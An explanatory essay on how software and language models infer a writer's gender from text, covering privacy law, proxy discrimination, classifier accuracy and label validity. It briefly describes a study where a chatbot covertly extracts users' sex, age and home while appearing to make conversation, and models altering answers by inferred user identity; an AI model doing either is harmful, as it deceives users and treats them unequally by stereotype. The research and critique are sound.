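# Inferring gender from what people write: privacy, consent, discrimination and stereotypes

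## What it means to infer a person's gender from their writing

Men and women write slightly differently on average, and software can use the differences to guess the gender of someone who never stated it. This is part of a wider task called author profiling, which means predicting characteristics of a writer, such as gender, age or native language, from their text. The text is usually user-generated, such as forum posts, product reviews, tweets, blogs and conversations with a chatbot. In most legal systems sex, like race and age, is a protected attribute, which means the law forbids certain kinds of unequal treatment based on it. A guess about it can therefore contribute to unlawful discrimination.

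Suppose someone posts for two years on a home-repair forum under the name "gravelpath". The posts are about damp walls and bad plumbers, and none of them mentions gender. Without asking gravelpath, the company that runs the forum feeds every member's posts to a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, which labels gravelpath's account "female, 91%". At best, the number means that about ninety-one of every hundred members with that score are women. The makers of a particular system have to check whether its scores can be read this way.

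### Four ways to hold an attribute

The company could have recorded a gender for this account in other ways. The simplest is that the user disclosed it. In its draft *Guidelines 8/2020 on the targeting of social media users* (2020), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, lists gender among the details people give when they open a social media account. Its example is a shop that wants to advertise gentlemen's shoes to men between 30 and 45 who list their status as single. Those men may not have expected the advertisement, but they know which details they entered when they signed up.

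A service can also observe people by recording what they do, such as which pages they open, where their phone is, and how long they pause over a picture. Gender is hard to observe in this way. The forum can log that gravelpath writes late at night and reads the plumbing threads. Perhaps the closest it could get to observing gender is a record that gravelpath had joined a women-only board, and even then someone has to make the small inference from membership to gender.

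An inferred attribute is one that somebody else has concluded a person has. The *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), from the Article 29 Working Party, the advisory body that preceded the European Data Protection Board, describe the result as "new" personal data, which the person never provided. The guidelines also use the Council of Europe's division of profiling into three stages: collecting data, analysing it automatically for correlations, and applying a correlation to an individual. On the forum, the first two stages may not involve gravelpath at all. Other people stated their gender somewhere, a program found which words went with which answer, and the company applied the pattern to gravelpath, who had stated nothing. Withholding one's gender therefore gives little protection when enough other people have disclosed theirs.

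People also know far less about this route than about the others. The OECD's *Understanding enhanced access to and sharing of data* reproduces a table, based on 2014 work by the privacy specialist Martin Abrams, that rates people's awareness of different kinds of data about them. Awareness is high for social media posts and low for statistical inferences. Gravelpath knows about all the posts but probably doesn't know that the label exists.

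The last route produces no gender label, because it works through a proxy, a piece of information that stands in for an attribute because the two correlate. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the standard example of a bank whose system predicts from postcodes who will default on a loan. Because postcodes correlate with racial origin, the bank ends up refusing people of one origin although it holds no data on race. Suppose the forum company deletes all its gender labels and trains a new program to predict, from members' vocabulary, who will click on advertisements for well-paid building jobs. If women on the forum have clicked less often in the past, words that women use more will lower a member's score, and gravelpath will see fewer of the advertisements although the company holds no record of anyone's gender.

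Data can therefore still reveal a person's gender after the gender attribute is deleted. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) points out that a name on a résumé can reveal gender, and so can a browsing history, even though no single page visit would. Computer scientists call leaving out the protected attribute "fairness through unawareness" and consider it ineffective for this reason.

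Not every word that correlates with gender is a case of discrimination. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) distinguishes a feature's capacity to serve as a proxy, which he treats as a matter of degree, from its actual use as one, which is a question about causes. Emoticons could serve as a proxy for gender to some degree, since several studies have found that women use them more, but a program that ignores emoticons does not use them as one. The use of a proxy can also be unintentional. According to *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024), "proxy discrimination" in the United States historically referred to people who chose a proxy because of the group it pointed to, but the spread of algorithmic decisions has shifted concern towards systems that come to use one without anyone intending it.

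### Why text is an odd kind of behavioural data

Behavioural data is what a service records about people's activity, as opposed to what they tell it about themselves. People who classify data disagree about whether a forum post counts as behavioural. Abrams's table lists social media postings as data the person provided. The Board's draft guidelines put content a user has shared under observed data, along with location readings. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in his 2010 essay *A Revised Taxonomy of Social Networking Data*, classifies a blog entry as "disclosed" data but the topics a person writes about as "behavioral".

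Schneier's answer seems right. Gravelpath disclosed that the cellar wall is damp. The same post also shows how often gravelpath uses pronouns, how gravelpath uses exclamation marks, and a preference for "I think" over "obviously", none of which gravelpath set out to reveal. The gender label is inferred from these habits as well as from what the post says about the wall. It is a by-product of writing done for another purpose, in this case getting the wall fixed.

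Text also differs from other behavioural data, such as a phone's location, because people write for readers and adjust to them. *Computational Sociolinguistics* (Nguyen, Doğruöz and colleagues, 2015), a survey of computational work on language and society, makes this its central caution. Speakers have what linguists call agency, meaning that they choose from a repertoire of styles according to the audience and what they want from it. A woman may, for instance, play down her gender by writing in a way that readers associate with men. A real average difference between groups can still be a poor guide to how one woman will write in one setting. Gravelpath might write in clipped sentences on a forum full of builders, where that style gets taken seriously, and quite differently to a sister. A classifier given only the forum posts picks up characteristics of the writer mixed with the effects of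 the setting.

The same survey criticises the usual practice of treating gender as one of two fixed biological values. A person's gender identity can differ from their sex, and a two-way label does not show when it does.

In writing, the line between disclosing gender and inferring it is also blurred. French writers can disclose their gender through grammar, since a man writes *je suis allé* for "I went" and a woman writes *je suis allée*. Nguyen and colleagues describe a French classifier that improved when it was set to look for such constructions. English offers looser hints. Rangel, Rosso and colleagues (2016), in *Overview of the 4th Author Profiling Task at PAN 2016*, mention a team whose software searched for phrases such as "my wife" and "my girlfriend". Someone who writes "my wife" has disclosed a marriage, but to infer that the writer is male, the software must assume that a person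 with a wife is a man, which is false for some writers. "Never mentions gender" is therefore a matter of degree too, and gravelpath's case is an extreme one because gender can be inferred only from style and subject.

### From counting words to asking a chatbot

Stylometry, the measurement of writing style, dates to the late nineteenth century, when the American physicist Thomas Corwin Mendenhall compared word lengths in Shakespeare, Bacon and Marlowe. The aim then was to tell one author from another. Profiling instead means inferring which group an unknown author belongs to, and it grew quickly once researchers could train programs on large collections of text.

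Work on inferring gender from writing appears as early as *Refs on Gender variation in written text?* (Argamon, 2000), a message to a linguists' mailing list. Argamon wrote that he and his colleagues could tell male from female authors about 72% of the time using only "content-free" words such as pronouns and prepositions. He asked whether anyone knew of similar research, and said that most of the work he had found concerned speech. Two years later, *Automatically Categorizing Written Texts by Author Gender* (Koppel, Argamon and Shimoni, 2002) reported roughly 80% accuracy on formal documents by combining simple features of vocabulary and syntax.

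Those texts were formal, but blogs soon provided more everyday writing. In 2004 researchers gathered the collection that became Bar-Ilan University's *The Blog Authorship Corpus*, which has equal numbers of male and female bloggers in each age group and is free for non-commercial research. Many later studies relied on it. The equal numbers are convenient for testing because blind guessing scores 50%, but few real forums are so evenly split. Researchers then turned to Twitter, and websites such as TweetGenie and Gender Guesser let the public try some classifiers for fun.

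From 2013, PAN, a series of competitions in digital text forensics, ran a yearly contest that included predicting writers' gender. The organisers gave teams texts labelled with each writer's gender, then scored their software on writers it had not seen. The first edition covered age and gender in English and Spanish social media. The second added hotel reviews, and the third added Italian, Dutch and a separate task on personality. In 2016 the 22 teams had to train on tweets and profile the writers of other kinds of text, and on English social media most of them did worse at gender than the organisers' random baseline. The next year's task, described in PAN's *Author Profiling 2017* (2017), paired gender with regional varieties of English, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, and a team from Groningen won. Gender remained a task in 2018, and in 2019 the organisers combined it with distinguishing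 bots from human accounts.

In these contests, researchers score predictions against labels they call the ground truth. For much of the 2016 Twitter data, those labels were themselves inferences made by people. Rangel and colleagues explain that annotators had worked out each author's gender from a photograph and a name, and had thrown out the unclear cases.

Before earlier programs could learn to infer gender, someone had to collect thousands of texts with known authors, and a program trained on tweets might fail on reviews. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, removed that step. They have already been trained on enormous amounts of general text, so a user can simply ask. In an example from *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026), the request proposes a guessing game and supplies some Reddit comments, including one about a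 canoeing trip. The model's reply cites "buddies" and "city boys" as possible signs of a man. It also cites the author's post as treasurer of a canoe club, a role it says men more often fill. This is weaker evidence, and it reflects a common belief about men more than the author's style.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (October 2026) describes the ability of language models to infer authors' attributes from text as well established, citing work from 2023 onwards. But the models do not always rely on prose. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) tested models that can open web pages, and concluded that they inferred gender mainly from the account holder's first and last name. A pseudonym would remove that clue but not the subject matter. *DAIQ* (2025), an audit of what models conclude from users' questions, suggests that subject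 matter alone can be enough for a guess. One small model tended to guess "male" when questions involved doctors, bankers and software engineers, and "female" when they involved nurses and hospitality staff.

### Who makes these inferences, and why

Advertising is the most familiar use. A platform that sells access to "men aged 30 to 45" can use the gender people gave at sign-up, and has a commercial reason to guess it when they left it blank. Data brokers, which gather personal information from many sources and sell it, sort people into segments for advertisers too. Manufacturers have a milder interest. PAN gives the example of a company that uses blogs and online reviews to learn what sort of people like or dislike its products. That company could make do with totals and never label any one reviewer, whereas the operator of gravelpath's forum has labelled an individual. *A Right to Reasonable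 Inferences* (Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2018) says that Facebook may also be able to infer race, sexual orientation and political opinions.

Forensic linguists, who analyse language as evidence, work from a single text connected to a crime. If the police have an anonymous harassing message, even a rough profile of its author might narrow the search. A mistake is more serious here than in targeting a shoe advertisement, and the text is often much shorter than two years of forum posts.

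Sociologists and linguists infer gender to study how groups use language, because social media data rarely come with reliable demographic records. Engineers have found that some language software works better when it takes account of who is writing. Nguyen and colleagues list gains in predicting words, detecting cyberbullying and judging whether a text is positive or negative. They also note that knowing the writer's gender or age tends to help most where it is hardest to detect.

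Chatbots are the newest case and differ most from the others, because often nobody has asked for a gender at all. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, studied how markers of identity in a user's writing affect answers about medicine, law, politics, government benefits and salaries, and found that race, gender and age all consistently influenced the responses. This is called implicit personalisation, where a language model changes its answers to fit characteristics it has assumed about the user. Some of it might be welcome, for example in answers to medical questions. But the user sees only one answer and can't compare it with the different one that someone who wrote differently would have received. There may also be no stored label to ask about. In the terms used above, this can be closer to acting on a proxy than to storing an inferred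 attribute.

### The questions the label raises

Most people would first ask whether gravelpath's label is right, and how often such labels are right for people in general. Even if the label is correct, gravelpath can still object that the company had no business working it out. This is a complaint about privacy, and some people would make it about a wrong guess too. The company may reply that gravelpath accepted its terms of service. That raises a separate problem, which is whether anyone can meaningfully consent to conclusions they do not know are possible. Another is the position of the strangers whose posts the program learned its patterns from.

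Data protection rules govern whether the company may create and keep the label, while discrimination law mostly covers what the company then does to people, such as which job advertisements it shows them or what price it charges. The label can also harm people without their losing a job or paying more. If gravelpath asks the forum's new chatbot how to rewire a socket and it recommends calling an electrician, when it would have given a member labelled "male" the wiring diagram, the software has acted on a stereotype about women, whether or not gravelpath is a woman.

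## How software predicts gender from text, and how accurate it is

Software can predict gravelpath's gender from their posts in two ways. The older method is to train a classifier on texts by people of known gender. The newer method is to paste the posts into a language model and ask. Both combine many clues, most of them weak.

### A weight for every word

A program first turns each text into a list of counts, called features, that a classifier can use. One of the classifiers in *SOBR* (Emmery, Miotto and colleagues, 2024) used counts of single words, pairs of neighbouring words and runs of three characters in Reddit posts. The character runs pick up spelling habits, word endings and emoticons. Many systems also count punctuation marks and grammatical categories such as nouns and verbs, but adding features does not always improve accuracy. The Groningen team that won PAN's 2017 contest reported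 in *N-GrAM* (2017) that adding grammatical categories slightly lowered its accuracy on gender.

The program then learns a weight for each feature. It repeatedly scores the training texts, compares its answers with the writers' known genders, and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Words that women in the collection used more end up with positive weights, words that men used more end up with negative ones, and words that both used about equally, such as "the", end up near zero.

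To label a new writer, the program multiplies each count by its weight and adds up the results:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

Each x is how often a feature occurs, each w is its weight, and b is a starting value that depends on the mix of women and men in the training texts. If "I think" has a weight of 0.3 and "obviously" has a weight of −0.4, using "I think" twice and "obviously" once adds 0.2 to a post's score. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) converts the score into a probability. A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of 2.3 gives the 91% on gravelpath's label.

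### Twenty weak clues

Suppose a forum has equal numbers of women and men, and about 55% of the women but only 45% of the men use a lot of exclamation marks. The odds that a member who does so is a woman are about 1.2 to 1, barely better than a coin toss. But if a member has twenty such habits, and the habits are independent of each other, the odds multiply. Multiplying 1.2 by itself twenty times gives odds of about 38 to 1, or a 97% probability that the member is a woman. Adding up weights is the same calculation done with logarithms. The natural logarithm of 1.2 is about 0.18, twenty of those add up to about 3.65, and the formula above converts 3.65 into 97%.

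The result also depends on who uses the forum. If four in five members of a home-repair forum are men, the odds that a member is a woman start at 1 to 4. The same twenty clues then raise them to about 9.6 to 1, a probability of 91%.

But real clues are not independent. Someone who writes about knitting will also write about wool, needles and patterns, and a program that treats these as four clues counts one hobby four times. If each clue multiplies the odds by 1.2, but twenty overlapping clues contain only as much information as five independent ones, the true odds are 1.2 to the fifth power, or about 2.5 to 1, a probability of 71%. A program that multiplied all twenty would report 97%. Methods that fit all the weights together correct some of this, because they divide the weight among words that occur together. But they learn these overlaps from their training texts, and words may overlap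 differently in a new forum.

If twenty independent clues each point to the writer's actual gender about 55% of the time, all twenty will be right for only about one woman in 184,000. A more typical woman has eleven clues pointing to "woman" and nine to "man", which gives odds of 1.44 to 1, or a 59% chance, that she is a woman. Overall, a classifier using twenty such clues would be right about 66% of the time, and it would need roughly 85 to reach 80%. The need for many clues is the main reason two years of posts reveal more than a paragraph does.

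### Topic and style

Some clues come from what people write about, such as the word "boiler", and others mostly from how they write, such as pronouns, punctuation and sentence length. A classifier processes both as counts, without distinguishing between them. Argamon's 72% accuracy from pronouns and prepositions suggests that style alone contains some information about gender, but a program that also has access to the topic will use that too.

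Topic can be a strong clue to gender, but its strength depends heavily on where people are writing. On a general website, the word "damp" might count slightly towards "man". On gravelpath's forum everyone writes about damp, so the word barely helps predict a writer's gender. Emmery and colleagues warn that a classifier can do unfairly well when researchers collect its labelled authors from the same subreddit (a themed forum on Reddit), because it may just be learning words peculiar to that forum.

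### When the kind of text changes

This dependence on place shows when researchers train a classifier on one kind of text and test it on another. According to *ABI Neural Ensemble Model for Gender Prediction* (Vanmassenhove, Moryossef and colleagues, 2019), the best systems trained on tweets were 80% to 85% accurate on English tweets. In PAN's 2016 contest, where systems trained on tweets were tested on other kinds of text, the best scores were 76% for English, 73% for Spanish and 62% for Dutch. All of this text was still social media in a broad sense.

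A change of dataset alone can lower accuracy. When the Groningen team trained its system on PAN's English data from 2016 and tested it on the 2017 data, accuracy was 75%. Training on 2017 and testing on 2016 gave 70%. Both figures were well below the system's accuracy when the training and test texts came from the same year. Adding the 2016 texts to the 2017 training set made the results worse, although more data normally helps.

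Accuracy drops more when the kinds of text used for training and testing have less in common. Vanmassenhove and colleagues won a 2019 contest on Dutch tweets, YouTube comments and news by combining 25 models. The combination averaged 65% accuracy when the training data included the same kind of text as the test, and 56% when it did not. Their simpler models did worse. Some counted words that earlier research on Dutch speech had linked to men, such as *ja* and *nee* ("yes" and "no"), or to women, such as *ik* ("I") and *verschrikkelijk* ("terrible"). On unfamiliar kinds of text, the best set of features for these models included the men's list and reached 53%, not much better than chance.

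Classifiers can do poorly even when a language's grammar gives clues to the writer's gender. Italian, like French, often marks the speaker's gender in adjectives and participles. In a 2018 Italian contest that trained classifiers on some kinds of text and tested them on another, scores ranged from 51% on YouTube comments to 64% on children's writing.

If a company buys a gender classifier trained on tweets and runs it on a home-repair forum, the classifier will probably be less accurate than advertised. The size of the drop is hard to know without testing the classifier on posts by members whose gender the company already knows.

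### Asking a language model

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) used a program that places a person's comments between two fixed pieces of text. These contain instructions for a language model to work out attributes such as age, location and sex, explain its reasoning, and give its three best guesses in order.

Sometimes people explicitly state their gender in their comments, and the model only has to find the statement. Such statements are rare. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, sorted 1.24 million messages to ChatGPT by the personal information in them, and their figures imply that only about one message in a thousand disclosed the writer's gender. But a person may write thousands of messages, and the model needs only one that discloses their gender.

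Language models differ from word-counting classifiers most in their world knowledge. Staab and colleagues give the example of a comment by someone who went to school in Switzerland and then had to do "RS" before university. RS is recruit school, the start of Swiss military service, which is compulsory only for men. A word-counting classifier could use this clue only if Swiss recruits had written enough of its training texts to give "RS" a weight. A language model can connect the abbreviation to the conscription rule using what it learned from other texts.

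Language models also learn statistical patterns, such as which jobs men and women tend to hold. Staab and colleagues tested this on census records, rather than prose, from New York residents born outside the United States. They gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, each person's occupation, income, age, birthplace, area and working hours. It predicted their sex almost as well as a program trained on about 100,000 such records. Such knowledge is useful on average but hard to separate from stereotype. If most plumbers are men, assuming that a plumber is a man will usually be right, but it will be wrong for every woman who is a plumber.

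Finally, the model can respond to style, as a classifier does. It is hard to tell how much each kind of clue contributes to a given answer. The model will produce an explanation when asked, but that is also generated text and may leave out the clues that led to the guess.

### What GPT-4 could do in 2023

Staab and colleagues ran the first broad test of this ability, and their results on gender vary a great deal with the set-up. They first used data from PAN's *Author Profiling 2018* (2018), a contest with profiles of 100 tweets each, half by women and half by men. GPT-4 was right about 1,715 of 1,900 people, or 90.2%. The contest had also let teams use images, but among systems that used only English text, the best had scored 82.2% after being trained for the task.

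The two numbers come from different people's tweets. Staab and colleagues had no access to the contest's final test set, so they drew a sample of the same size from the training data and describe the results as "not directly comparable". Some of the tweets may also have been in GPT-4's training data. Still, the eight-point gap is large, given that the top three systems in the contest were within 1.2 points of each other.

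Trained classifiers sometimes outperform language models. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), they did better than Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, at predicting every personal trait tested. The researchers add that it is hard to confirm that a language model was not trained on a dataset that is already published.

For their main experiment, Staab and colleagues collected 520 Reddit profiles, and GPT-4's guesses about sex matched the researchers' labels 97.8% of the time. The researchers made these labels by reading the comments, not by asking the users. They also used the names of the subreddits, which GPT-4 did not get. They recorded a sex for 311 people and rated their certainty from 1 to 5. The test used only labels with a certainty of at least 3, which leaves about 279 people.

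The 97.8% therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with human readers on profiles where the readers felt fairly sure. It excludes the other 241 people, who presumably include the hard cases. The researchers had also chosen subreddits where people were likely to reveal personal details, and they rated three quarters of the sex labels at the two easiest levels. If a reader and GPT-4 both label a woman as a man because she talks about engines, GPT-4's answer counts as correct.

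The experiment does show that GPT-4 could do what an attentive human reader does, at about a hundredth of the cost and in far less time. Labelling all eight attributes took the researchers roughly 112 hours. Before models could do this work, the time and money needed to read thousands of strangers' comments gave those strangers some protection.

A further experiment simulated a chatbot that tries to find out a user's sex, age and home while appearing to make conversation. Because testing this on real people would have been unethical, GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, who were based on 20 invented profiles and instructed not to reveal private information. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot correctly inferred the user's sex 67.9% of the time. The sample of profiles is small, and GPT-4 may guard private information differently from a real person.

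### Newer models, shorter texts and speech

More recent studies have used better labels or harder texts, and most of their results are well below 97.8%.

Zaman and Garimella's study is probably the closest to the situation of an ordinary chatbot user. They collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who had agreed to donate them, and took each person's gender from the recruitment platform's records. They removed messages that explicitly mentioned gender, age, family role or similar details, then asked Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to guess each person's gender. The results imply that the model was right for 76% of the people. Since 697 of them were men, a program that always answered "male" would have been right for 66%. A classifier the researchers trained on features of the histories had an accuracy between those two figures.

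So the model did extract some information from the text that remained, but it was only about ten percentage points more accurate than always guessing the same gender. It correctly identified 89% of the men but only half of the women. In its written reasons, it repeatedly treated Linux, software engineering and finance as signs of a man. The same model had removed the disclosures and then guessed, so it could have left in hints that it didn't recognise as disclosures but that still helped it guess.

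Extra text often made little difference. When the model classified someone correctly, it typically settled on its answer within the first 5% of the history for men, the shortest stretch the researchers tried, and within the first 20% for women. This only partly fits the earlier arithmetic. Independent clues would keep adding up, but someone who asks about Linux in January will probably ask about it again in June, and the second question adds little information.

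Gender was much harder to predict from formal speeches. Yang, Han and Baldwin (2025), in *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five language models to guess the gender of members of the European Parliament from their speeches. They took the correct answers mainly from the pronouns in the members' Wikipedia articles. The models were right 60% to 65% of the time, on a test set in which 59% of the speakers were men. The weakest, a small Llama model, did one percentage point better than always answering "male", and GPT-4o, a successor to the GPT-4 of 2023, did two points better. Yang and colleagues note that these speeches rarely mention the speaker's gender and use formal language full of irony and indirect criticism. Politicians discussing a committee report probably also sound more alike than Reddit users do, and staff may have written some of the speeches.

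In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) predicted traits from single Reddit comments, which can be as short as a sentence. They converted more than a million comments into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then trained simple classifiers on the lists. The labels came from what users had said about themselves elsewhere on the site. Gender was the easiest to predict of the seven traits they tried, which included age, country and personality type. The score was on average 0.25 higher than that of a program that always gives the most common answer.

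That gain of 0.25 is less impressive than it sounds, because it is measured against a program that always gives the same answer. The score is macro F1, which averages performance over the two genders, so a program that ignores one of them scores poorly. On an evenly split sample, always giving the same answer scores 0.33 and tossing a coin scores 0.50, so the gain would mean a score of about 0.58, a little better than the coin. The same gain means more when one gender outnumbers the other. Agarwalla and Sayer also searched for promising combinations of subreddit and trait before the main test, so their average is for favourable cases.

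Their results by forum suggest that guesses about which topics reveal people's traits can be wrong. Forums about feminism did not make gender especially easy to predict. Forums about money were among the best for predicting traits in general, partly because people there describe their circumstances and write things like "I'm a single male".

Transcripts of speech are another source of text, now that people dictate messages and record meetings. In *SPARC*, Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026) gave language models about 200 words from one podcast speaker and 20 utterances from another, and asked how likely it was that the two were of the same sex. The best model, GPT-5-mini, had an error rate of 37.7% when the passages came from different episodes, compared with 50% by chance. Older programs that compare texts by their general similarity did hardly better than chance.

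An error rate of 37.7% means about 62% of the answers were right, but this cannot be compared directly with the 76% for ChatGPT histories, because judging a pair is harder than judging a person. A system that was right about each speaker 75% of the time, with independent errors, would be right about only 62.5% of pairs. The labels were also less certain because a program had inferred each speaker's sex from their voice. This may matter little, since a majority of three listeners agreed with the program on 98% of 50 recordings in a small check.

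Stronger models than these already exist, and they may well do better on long, informal histories, which contain many small facts to connect. On a short or formal text, the text itself may limit accuracy, because no model can recover information the text doesn't contain.

### What to ask of an accuracy figure

The most useful comparison for any accuracy figure is the score a program would get by giving everyone the same answer. Zaman and Garimella also looked at a subgroup of 212 people in India who had donated both their ChatGPT histories and their Google searches. The model scored 0.88 on their ChatGPT histories and 0.90 on their searches, compared with 0.76 on the whole group's ChatGPT histories. (These are weighted F1 scores, which count each gender in proportion to its numbers.) But 174 of the 212 were men, and always answering "male" would have scored about 0.74, so much of the apparent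 improvement comes from the subgroup's gender mix.

The same caution applies to the results of Emmery and colleagues. Their best classifier scored 0.825 on samples of up to 1,500 words by Reddit users, while always guessing the most common gender scored 0.706. These figures are labelled macro F1 but are probably closer to plain accuracy, because guessing the same gender every time cannot score above 0.5 on macro F1 when there are two classes.

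Accuracy also depends on what information the software is given. In *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025), GPT-5 got gender right 91% of the time from usernames alone, and 98% of the time when it also had the display name, a short biography and the profile picture. These figures are little evidence of how well software can infer gender from writing, and they wouldn't apply to someone with a username like "gravelpath" and no picture. Studies of prose have a milder version of this problem. Emmery and colleagues took their labels from posts where people stated their gender and age in a form like "(F34)", then deleted those patterns from the texts. They acknowledge that other statements beginning "I'm a" are hard to remove completely. A classifier that finds these statements will seem better at inferring gender from writing style than it is.

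The meaning of an accuracy score also depends on where the gender labels come from. People who state their own gender can lie or joke, but they are in a position to know it. When the labels come from a reader's impression or a voice classifier, a high score means the software's predictions match the reader's impression or the classifier's output.

The meaning of an accuracy figure also depends on whether the software had to answer. *GraphProfiler* (2026) instructs a language model to give a person's sex only if the text refers to it explicitly or concretely, and otherwise to write "Unknown". This rule is sensible, but it means accuracy can be measured in two ways. A system that answers for 300 people out of 1,000 and gets 290 right is 97% accurate on the people it labelled, but it has correctly labelled 29% of everyone. An advertiser who wants to reach all the women on a forum would care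 about the 29%, and a member who receives a label would care about the 97%.

A model can give the same answer repeatedly and still be wrong. In *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026), researchers ran GPT-4o-mini twice on tweets by the same 1,000 people from PAN's 2017 data. It gave 97.4% of them the same gender both times, but was right about only about 84% of them in each run, so it repeated most of its mistakes. If gravelpath's forum ran such a model again and got "female" again, it would learn very little about whether that label was correct.

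Finally, the software should be tested under conditions similar to those in which it will be used. The people in the test should not also be in the training data, because a program can learn to recognise individuals. Emmery and colleagues therefore recommend dividing a collection by author. The test texts should be of the same kind and about the same length as those the software will later process. To check gravelpath's 91% in this way, the company would have to ask some of the forum's other members for their gender.

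## What a gender label measures, and who is misclassified

Suppose the company checks the classifier by asking some of its members for their gender. Their answers will depend on how it words the question. Some people will answer "What sex were you recorded as at birth?" differently from "How do you identify?", and others won't answer a form with only two options. The classifier's measured accuracy therefore depends on which answers the company treats as correct.

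### Sex, identity, expression and other people's guesses

Sex recorded at birth is the category, usually male or female, that medical staff give a baby based on its body. Gender identity is the gender a person understands themselves to have. The two match for cisgender people and differ for transgender people. Some people are non-binary, meaning neither "man" nor "woman" properly describes them. Gender expression is how people present gender through clothes and behaviour, arguably including writing. Expression does not determine identity, so a man can write in a way that most readers associate with women.

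The gender that other people guess from a name, a photograph or a voice depends on the observer as well as the person. Lockhart, King and Munsch, in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, give the example of "Andrea", which is typically a woman's name in the United States and a man's name in Italy.

For most people all four agree, so a researcher can confuse them without noticing. How software treats the minority for whom they differ depends on which of the four its training labels recorded.

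People also disagree about what gender is. *Gender as a Variable in Natural-Language Processing* (Larson, 2017) describes three of the many views. The everyday view treats sex and gender as the same thing, with two categories. On the performative view, gender consists of behaviour that society expects from people of a given sex, including how they use language. If so, writing is one of the ways people do gender, and it doesn't reveal gender as a blood test reveals a blood group. Some psychologists instead score people on traits they class as masculine or feminine, such as independence and sympathy. Those scores go out of date. Women's masculinity scores on one well-known questionnaire from 1974 rose steadily over 15 years, presumably because women's lives had changed since the questions were written.

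### Where the labels come from

A classifier learns to reproduce its training labels, whatever they record. Larson examined where well-known studies of gender and language got their labels, and found that hardly any defined gender and many did not explain who had assigned the labels. Koppel and colleagues, for example, took theirs from the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts, without saying how they had been assigned.

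Studies of blogs usually took the gender from the blogger's own profile. Of the common methods, this probably comes closest to measuring gender identity. But if the site offered only "male" and "female", a non-binary blogger had to pick one or leave the question blank, and some bloggers may have lied. A classifier trained on these labels learns to predict which gender a blogger selected in their profile.

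Twitter profiles do not display a gender, so researchers had to find another way to label users. One team started from accounts connected to sororities, fraternities, and hygiene products for men and women, which gave it about 500 users of each gender. A classifier trained on those users learns, in part, to tell sorority members from fraternity members, so it might do badly on someone like a retired woman.

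Another team judged bloggers' gender by reading their blogs for first names, explicit statements and language that seemed typical of one gender. Training a classifier on such labels is partly circular, because the classifier learns the readers' expectations and then scores well for repeating them. This is less of a problem with PAN's 2016 labels, which were based on photographs and names that the classifier never sees, but those labels still record an annotator's impression of each person.

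In *Gender Identity and Lexical Variation in Social Media* (2014), Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen looked up each Twitter user's first name in US Social Security records and assigned the gender that most people with that name had. The classifier therefore learns to distinguish the writing of people who use names mostly given to girls from the writing of people who use names mostly given to boys. This label can fit some transgender people better than their birth records do. If a transgender woman has chosen a woman's name, the method labels her "female", which matches her identity.

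### Larson's guidelines

Larson recommends that researchers say what they mean by gender, use it only when their question requires it, explain exactly how they assigned it, and respect that some people find it difficult to answer when asked their gender.

The advice to leave gender out is the easiest to ignore. Adding gender to a questionnaire takes almost no effort, and researchers who have the answers may be tempted to check whether women answered differently from men. Larson thinks the best way to resist is not to ask, except when researchers need gender to check their software for bias.

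Larson calls self-identification the "gold standard" for assigning gender labels because it respects people's autonomy and because people usually know their own gender. Researchers who use profile data should still consider how many users left the field blank, gave a false answer or found no option that fitted. Researchers who judge users' gender themselves should publish their instructions and report how often two judges agreed.

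Asking people their gender respectfully is difficult. Offering only two options excludes some people, adding "other" may insult them, and a long list draws attention to the question. In an earlier study, Larson used an empty text box, received eight different labels, and grouped them into "Gender F" and "Gender M". Larson concedes that this still produced two categories, but readers could see how the labels were grouped and object to it.

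The four guidelines do not require any particular theory of gender, so a company could follow them all and still sort everyone into two groups. Following them would make the company's mistakes easier for outsiders to spot, but might not reduce the number of mistakes.

### Checking names against self-reported gender

Researchers have often tested software that infers gender from names by comparing its guesses with human guesses, but Lockhart and colleagues asked the people themselves. They emailed almost 140,000 people who had published articles in sociology, economics and communication journals, and 19,924 (14%) filled in a survey about their gender and other characteristics. Lockhart and colleagues then ran four name-based tools on the authors' published names.

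The most popular tool, genderize.io, was wrong about 4.6% of the people it labelled. It was wrong 3.5 times as often for women as for men, and the figures imply error rates of roughly 7% for women and 2% for men. For Chinese women the rate was 43%, compared with 13% for Chinese men. Much of the error for Chinese names comes from spelling. In Chinese characters, one name may be masculine and another feminine, but both appear as "Zhang, Wei" in English-language databases. Collecting more names in the Latin alphabet would not help, because that spelling leaves out the characters that distinguish them.

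The tool can only answer "man" or "woman", so it was wrong about every non-binary author. It was also wrong about 57% of transgender authors, mainly because it had no non-binary category. Of those errors, 92% concerned people who were also non-binary. The error rate for transgender men was 8%. The survey included only 97 transgender people, so the smaller percentages are based on very few cases.

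These errors come from classifying names, and there is no reason to expect the result for Chinese women to recur when classifiers use prose instead. But any classifier that can only output "male" or "female" will misclassify every non-binary writer, however much text it has.

### What X guessed about its users

X, formerly Twitter, infers a gender for users who have not given one, and users can look it up. Fosch-Villaronga, Mut-Piña and colleagues (2025) compared these inferences with users' own reports in *User perceptions of misgendering algorithms*. In November 2023 they recruited about 1,500 people with X accounts through Prolific, a website that finds participants for research. Just over 700 said they had not specified a gender when they registered. These people logged in, found the gender on their account, and reported whether it was right.

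| Group | Share who said X's label was wrong |
|---|---|
| Women | 13% |
| Men | 7% |
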